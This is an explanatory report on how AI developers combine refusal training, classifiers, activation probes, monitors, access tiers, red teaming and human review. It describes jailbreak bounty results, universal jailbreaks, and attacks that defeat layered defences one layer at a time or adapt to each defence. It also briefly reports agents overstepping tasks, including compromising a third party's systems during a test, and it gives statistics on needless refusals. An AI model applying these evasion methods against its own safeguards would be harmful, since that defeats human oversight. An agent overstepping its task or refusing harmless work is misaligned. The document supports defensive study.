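# How technical safeguards, red teaming and human oversight work together in AI safety

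## What are technical safeguards, red teaming and human oversight?

Technical safeguards, red teaming and human oversight are the main ways AI developers try to keep their systems from causing harm. A technical safeguard is a measure inside an AI system or its surroundings that automatically prevents, blocks or detects harmful behaviour. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find its faults before adversaries do. In human oversight, people approve, review, interrupt or investigate what a system does, and decide whether to release it.

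These systems are mostly large language models. People use them as chatbots, which answer questions, and increasingly as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's worst failures usually start with what someone asks it, but an agent can do damage while carrying out an ordinary task.

### A harmful request to a chatbot

If a person wants a chatbot's help to cultivate a dangerous pathogen, the developer has a chance to stop them before they type anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting users and closing criminal accounts among current practices. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

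Once the request arrives, the model may decline it. Developers use refusal training to teach this behavior, rewarding the model for turning down harmful requests. The training does not always work. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to one system.

Developers put other software around the model, including classifiers, which are models that label text or another model's internal activity as harmful or harmless. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once on conversations with its model Claude, each checking for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. OpenAI has a similar arrangement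 for biology. According to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company's filters block a response that looks unsafe, and the block triggers an automated review and, when needed, a human one. This is an example of escalation, which means passing a flagged case to a stronger check, a human reviewer or an outside authority.

The last safeguard is account enforcement, which happens after the conversation and means warning, restricting or banning users who break the rules. To find them, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse looks harmful only in aggregate. For example, someone who splits a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions might pass every earlier check but still be caught at this stage.

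Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its parameters to remove the refusal training, and the developer's classifiers and account bans do not apply to the downloaded copy.

### A risky action by an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files off a company's shared drive, and the agent is about to delete a folder the company still needs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released that September, covers several points at which software or a person could intervene.

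One is the sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, certain commands that would run outside the sandbox go to a separate model for what the company calls auto-review. If that model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent to avoid similar actions. Agents also work under a confirmation policy, a set of rules about when to ask the user before going ahead. In this case, asking the user first would probably save the folder.

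A monitor is an automated system that watches what a model or agent does and blocks it or raises an alert. Astra's monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review an action before a paused task continues, while a task that runs through the company's programming interface stops. The most serious alerts page OpenAI's security team. For work inside the company, the monitoring pages staff who can shut down the job.

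A command can delete a folder before anyone can answer a pager, so the checks that run before the command matter most here. People mainly handle tasks that software has already paused, or deal with the aftermath.

### What each part does

Safeguards act on each case and have to work at a scale that no staff could match. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Training and the rules developers write determine in advance what safeguards can do.

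Red teaming provides information about those safeguards. One common result is the break rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. But the findings protect users only if someone fixes the faults. When OpenAI prepared its always-on agents, which it calls dots, testers posed as coworkers and online services to try to extract data or hijack the agent. OpenAI found that it needed to strengthen how dots handle sensitive disclosures and ask for confirmation. It rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, and the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios.

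OpenAI launched dots knowing that some faults remained, because it judged that the attacks needed considerable preparation, together with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. No classifier can make that judgement, so it requires human oversight, which deals with questions that software cannot settle. At OpenAI, an internal safeguards report goes to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides whether the protections are sufficient for a launch. A developer can justify such a decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

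Human oversight also includes more routine work. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account, describes reviewers who decide edge cases and audit the automated systems, so that people check the classifiers as well as the users. These reviewers have weaknesses too, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

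The pathogen case is usually called misuse, because a person uses the system to cause harm, while the deleted folder is called misbehaviour, because the system does something nobody asked for and nobody intends harm. OpenAI treats the two as separate pathways to severe damage, each with its own safeguards. One practical reason is what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which agents working through a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then paused some training of frontier models for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure.

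A measure that works well against misalignment can be useless against misuse, and vice versa. Asking the user to confirm an action is a good defence against a careless agent, but a criminal user will simply approve it. Banning an account removes a malicious user, but it doesn't fix an agent that oversteps an honest user's instructions, and the agent will do the same to the next user. Refusal training teaches a model to decline objectionable requests, so it doesn't apply when an agent oversteps a harmless request, such as one to tidy a shared drive. A monitor for unauthorised actions may miss an agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's orders, which is a good reason for OpenAI to run a misuse monitor alongside its misalignment monitor.

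Prompt injection falls between the two. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. Asking the user for confirmation works here too, because the user does not intend harm. Banning the account would punish the victim.

### Misses and false alarms

Safeguards and reviewers can make two kinds of error. They can let a harmful case through (a miss, or false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive).

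In OpenAI's tests of refusals in biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless questions, compared with 1.1% for Sol. If these rates held for 100,000 biology questions, of which 1,000 were dangerous, Astra would respond unsafely to about 2 dangerous questions and Sol to about 57, while Astra would needlessly refuse about 2,180 harmless questions and Sol about 1,090.

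| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 1,000 dangerous requests | 57 | 2 |
| False alarms among 99,000 harmless requests | 1,089 | 2,178 |

The newer model allows far fewer dangerous requests but refuses twice as many harmless ones. Most people would accept that tradeoff for questions about pathogens, but few would for cooking advice.

The numbers also bear on human review. If Astra refused all the dangerous requests it handled safely, and every refusal went to a person, that person would read 3,176 cases, of which 2,178 were innocent. Were dangerous requests ten times rarer, as they might well be, about 96 of every 100 cases in the pile would be innocent. A false alarm rate of 2% sounds small, but when nearly all traffic is harmless it can bury the reviewers. (The traffic here is invented, and error rates in real use may differ from those in a test.)

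### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

No single check catches everything, so developers use several so that one can stop what another misses. This approach is called defence in depth and has roots in nuclear engineering. Its best-known illustration comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper written for doctors, compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as pilots and anaesthetists, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on the patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, gives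 the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The defences against this include a convention for marking sides on scans, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and another check in the operating room.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years, but an organisation can also find and fix them before an accident, which it can seldom do with a tired operator's slip.

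If a developer trained both a model's refusals and its classifier on the same examples, a gap in those examples could make both fail on the same inputs. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A second layer adds less protection the more often it fails on the same cases as the first.

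Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss cheese model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later contributed the cheese image. They review complaints that the model is simplistic and too general, and defend it because it covers whole systems and high-risk industries still use it.

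*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, a limitation that matters more here. In the model, holes line up by chance. This describes many accidents fairly well, including some of an agent's blunders, but an attacker probes each slice, remembers what worked and tries again, so a rare alignment of holes may not stay rare for long. Red teaming is largely an attempt to do the same search before an attacker does.

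### The International AI Safety Report on defence in depth

The *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes research for policymakers. Governments started it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with contributions from over 100 experts. Its interim November edition, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), uses Reason's Swiss cheese model to show four layers of defence. Training interventions limit what a model is disposed to do. Deployment interventions, such as classifiers, make harmful output harder to obtain. Monitoring after deployment helps detect misuse. The fourth layer, societal resilience, lies outside the technology and is society's capacity to resist and recover from harm.

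In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. None of these is fully effective, but together they cut the risk substantially. The layers include measures well outside the AI company, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, which still work after a chatbot has given an answer it should have withheld. Bengio and colleagues expect the approach to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with systemic risks.

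They are much less sure how well it works. They think layering flawed measures can give much stronger protection, but the November edition points to important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. Models and attacks change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. The February edition adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

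According to the November edition, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts at prompt injection still succeeded about half the time. That figure applies to models released up to mid-2025, and the best models have improved since. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own automated tests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI averaged its rate over single queries, while an attacker with ten attempts needs only one to work.

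## How do the technical safeguards work, and what does each one stop?

The earliest safeguard takes effect months before anyone sends a request, when the developer chooses what the model will learn from.

### Removing dangerous training data

Developers often use classifiers to find and remove hazardous material from training data. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to filter out some harmful and sensitive content, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

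The filter runs once, so answering a question takes no extra computing. It matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

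In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried data removal with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, taking cyberattack material out of the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The score would therefore have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, which reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

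That is a small effect for a deliberate effort, probably for two reasons. First, finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skill as debugging, and Moonshot was selling a coding model. Second, the removal may have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. If so, the base had already been trained on whatever hacking material K3 was. Removal may work better in biology, where a would-be attacker depends more on particular facts, but the Kimi result doesn't show whether it does.

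Data removal doesn't screen requests, so it produces no false alarms in the usual sense. But it weakens the model for everyone, including people who defend computer systems. Someone with the weights and a collection of hacking material can also try to train the skill back in.

### Refusal training

Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's version of refusal training, teaches the model the written safety policy as well as rewarding it for refusing harmful requests. First, a model answers requests with the policy in its prompt and reasons about which rules apply. OpenAI then trains the model on those examples with the policy removed, so that it has to recall the rules. During the reinforcement learning that follows, another model grades the answers with the policy available to it. OpenAI hopes a model that knows the rules can handle requests unlike any of its examples.

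For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built its biology examples from real and synthetic conversations, some of them based on threat scenarios. It added more examples of the kinds of requests that earlier models had wrongly refused or wrongly answered. The results for five models show how hard it is to decide which requests to refuse. The table converts OpenAI's scores, measured without classifiers, into errors per 1,000 requests.

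| Model | Unsafe replies to severe biology requests | Needless refusals of harmless biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 304 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 22 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI cut unsafe replies by more than half but doubled needless refusals. By the time of Sol, it had almost eliminated needless refusals, but unsafe replies had risen somewhat. Astra's result is much better than OpenAI could have achieved by just trading one kind of error for the other, so the training itself has probably improved.

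Models refuse less reliably when someone is trying to get past their refusals. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra 91.5%. The model that answers a request also decides whether to answer it, so wording that changes how it interprets the request also changes that decision.

A refusal rate also depends heavily on the questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models before release using its own prompts. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, far fewer than OpenAI's own test would suggest, and answered 99% of the safe ones.

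A model can lose its refusal behaviour between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of OpenAI's newest flagship. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The classifiers would have protected the public from this fault, but they would also have hidden it from anyone who tested only the finished product.

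Refusal training adds little computation at run time because it needs no second model, although a model that reasons about policy uses some computation for that reasoning.

### Classifiers on the input and output

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most thoroughly documented example, Anthropic's classifiers, which targeted universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

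The starting point was a constitution, here a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as dangerous.

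Anthropic then used the rules to generate the training data. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invented new attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new training set.

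This work produced two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt. The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge answers before they are finished. Chatbots show their answers word by word, and users would not put up with a long wait. At each token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. In training, Sharma and colleagues compared the estimate at every token with the label for the finished text. As training went on, they gave more weight to the highest estimate up to that point in the text, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop.

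The safeguard had two versions, and people often mix up their results. Paid red teamers attacked a prototype. The widely quoted figures for cost and false alarms come from a later, improved version.

To test the later version of the classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to act as the classifier without special training, it refused more harmless traffic and cost more.

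The 4.4% probably makes the system look slightly better than it is, because Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch the most of their own jailbreak prompts within fixed limits on false alarms. The 0.38-point figure is also for a constitution that covers only chemical weapons. When they used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%. False alarms also rose more for people who asked about chemistry than for everyone else, so the average understates the increase for them.

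Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed on a sample of prompts from the human red teamers. The model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training only reduced this to 14%. With an input classifier the rate was 2%, and with both classifiers it was 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many red teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, and so no longer asked for anything very harmful.

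### The paid trial and the public demo

Anthropic ran the paid trial through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Each had the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

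A model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a Claude model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much detail. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report had more than five successes, and the best red teamer had six across all their reports combined. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

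One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifier that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Red teamers who test only the classifier would miss such a bug. Most of the stronger reports succeeded by rewording the question in milder terms or by eliciting very long answers that earned points from the grader, so even the partial successes probably overstate how much useful help people obtained.

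The trial has a large weakness as evidence because the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. A filter that blocks nearly half of everything will also block many attacks, and Anthropic could not have sold such a product. The trial showed that a very strict classifier can withstand a few thousand hours of attack, but not whether a usable one could.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons that its classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total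 of $55,000.

Participants had some advantages that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate anyone who kept triggering them. But participants had only seven days, a limit that a real attacker would not face.

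Sharma and colleagues count universal jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who can't check the answers needs nearly all of them to be good. In a simple model, meant only as an illustration, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was their best red teamer's rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because the attacker gets good answers at every step.

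### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weaknesses of the older system. Its two classifiers worked separately, so attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get an answer in coded language that made sense only when read with the question. These tricks also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers can find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

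The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question alongside the answer as the model writes it. Red teamers then found high-risk attacks about half as often as before. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the usual detail. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

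To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, and the better classifier then decides. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share p of traffic goes on to the large one, the average cost is:

c₁ + p × c₂

In this system, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed around 10% of traffic on to it. Together they therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything, and the small one accounted for about 77% of that cost. Newer models and faster software reduced the cost further, making the cascade 5.4 times less expensive overall than the exchange classifier.

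Running the small classifier first saves money and makes its false alarms nearly harmless. When it flags an exchange, the large classifier checks it, and the user sees a refusal only if the large classifier flags it too. So the developer can set the small classifier to flag exchanges on slight evidence, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. But an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their stored attacks.

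### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

The next reduction in computation came from reusing the protected model's own activations, the long lists of numbers that pass intermediate results from one layer to the next as the model processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

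A probe like this has to score every token, but each training label shows only whether the exchange as a whole is harmful. If two exchanges begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, even though it is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by the probe's harm score there, so that innocent openings hardly counted. This also penalised confident false alarms heavily. To keep a single odd word from stopping an answer, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens.

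In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, the probe had a break rate of about 1.4% when it used activations from every layer. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built on the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback for researchers.

A probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for combining the two using their test data, which tends to inflate results. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the gain is probably real.

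In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula above gives about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a reduction of about 40 times compared with the exchange classifier. If the older pair still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add around 1%.

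| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system's classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting them block anything. They would have refused 0.050% of requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. The fairer reading is a modest fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests. The reduction in compute is much more impressive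 than the reduction in refusals.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours. At the older pair's rate, they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty scheme along the way, which makes the results harder to compare. Red teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the older pair that got the model to answer all the questions at half the usual detail, one against the exchange classifier, and none against either cascade. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

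### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check looks only at the topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. In the system OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to work through a written list of threats. The reasoner decides which category, if any, the reply belongs to and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk.

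The topic is easier to recognise than the intention, so the fast classifier has a simpler task than Anthropic's. An attacker has to disguise the whole subject to get past the fast classifier. But every biology student's innocent question also goes to the second stage, where a model that reasons before it decides uses far more compute than a probe. The extra compute is worthwhile because many of these questions are dual-use, meaning that the same laboratory advice could help make a vaccine or a weapon, and judging them depends on details.

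For Sol and Terra, the two larger of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. When the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while another check examines it. If that check finds no harm, the reply continues with only a short delay. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each one, which takes more work than moving a classifier that reads text to a new model.

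OpenAI tested the complete monitor on deliberately difficult cases. It flagged 94.8% of the harmful cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The monitor did better when given both the prompt and the reply than when given either alone. In biology, it flagged 87.7% of harmful cases from the prompt alone and 89.7% from the reply alone.

The weaker figure for cybersecurity is not surprising, because a security engineer who checks whether a flaw is real does almost exactly what an attacker does. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI also chose to accept more false alarms in cybersecurity. Its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and the company admits that this gets in the way of legitimate users. When the system blocks a request in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can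 retry it on a less capable model.

Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests.

### Access tiers for vetted users

A classifier can't distinguish a defender from an attacker when both type the same words, so the developer uses access tiers. These keep strict limits for the general public and loosen them for people who have proved their identity and purpose.

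OpenAI has two such programmes. Trusted Access for Cyber is open to security researchers and organisations that verify themselves, and its members can use GPT-5.6 for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw exists. Individual members must turn on stronger protection for their accounts or lose access. Trusted Access for Biology Research admits only organisations, after OpenAI reviews the institution and what it plans to do. Neither programme switches off monitoring, and both still block the most dangerous kinds of help.

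The tiers can also make the model stricter. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. Under that boundary, according to OpenAI, the model refuses most of the dual-use hacking requests it would normally accept. The same model can therefore treat the same question in three ways, depending on the account.

The Daybreak Blue tier can help defenders considerably by giving selected organisations more of Astra's abilities for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws, both Sol and Astra completed every task under Daybreak Blue's settings. OpenAI first opened advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later.

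Vetting needs hardly any computing, but staff have to check applications, and some legitimate users don't qualify, such as an independent researcher without an institution to vouch for them. Those users still face the public tier's full false alarm rate.

Vetting can miss a trusted person who turns out to be dishonest, or a thief who takes over an honest person's account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. A stolen account in a permissive tier is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one because some of the classifiers' limits are already relaxed for it.

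## How far can technical safeguards secure a system alone?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks AI companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sums up two years of testing. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried to break. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

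UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse and found the later one much harder to break. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Seven hours is also still less than a day's work for an expert, though a novice would need far longer.

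Protection also varied widely between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that UK AISI's team took about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Companies have focused most of their effort on a few dangerous subjects, and some of their monitors cover only those.

UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands an encoding that its weaker monitor can't read. Robustness seems to depend on how much work the developer puts into the safeguards.

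*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares how much it would cost an attacker to get past different developers' safeguards. The researchers randomly combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a combination that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They also tried 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance.

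| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Sol or Fable, which is a good result, but they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. UK AISI's experts, who could use such attacks, did find universal jailbreaks for Sol.

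### Attacking the layers one at a time

A layered system can look secure simply because nobody has attacked its layers in a sensible order. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STACK* on a pipeline they built from open-weight models. An input classifier screened the request, the model, Qwen3-14B, could refuse it, and an output classifier checked the finished answer.

They tried several classifiers and set each pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far too many for a commercial product. The best classifier was Gemma 2, an ordinary Google language model with a few worked examples in its prompt. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had trained for the job from the same base model.

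The test questions came from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. The strongest conventional attack rewrote each question up to 40 times using persuasion techniques. It did not succeed on any question against the Gemma 2 pipeline.

McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the components separately. They looked for text that would get a request past the input classifier, used the persuasion technique on the model, and looked for more text that would get the answer past the output classifier. The combined attack, which they call STACK, succeeded on 71% of the questions.

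This attack relied on knowing which component had blocked each failed attempt. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed would need about a million tries on average to get past all three at once (100 × 100 × 100). An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep what worked on one layer while attacking the next, would need about 300 (100 + 100 + 100).

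McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each system's components separately. At the time, Claude Opus 4's programming interface showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5.

The researchers also tried the attack without this information, developing it on a stand-in pipeline and then using it on the Gemma 2 one. It succeeded on 33% of the questions. That figure probably overstates the attacker's success somewhat, because the researchers saved time by using tests on the target's individual components to help choose the best attack text. The transferred attack also wouldn't work against a classifier that reads an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

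It is hard to say how a commercial system would have fared. The high false alarm rate helped the defence, but the models were small and their classifiers lacked the extensive specialised training that Anthropic gives its own. The layers still provided some protection against STACK, which succeeded less often than the persuasion attack did against the model without classifiers.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make every refusal look the same and take the same time, whichever component caused it. One way is to run a request through all the stages even after one has flagged it. They also advise against releasing the classifiers or closely related models, because attackers can practise on them. In a shorter account, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), they add that the security of a layered system should be tested with attacks designed for layers.

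### Attackers who adapt

Much of the published research on defences has the same problem, because researchers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

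The automated attacks proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next prompt. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The defences worked in quite different ways:

- Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a prompt so that the model pays less attention to instructions hidden elsewhere. Prompt injections from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
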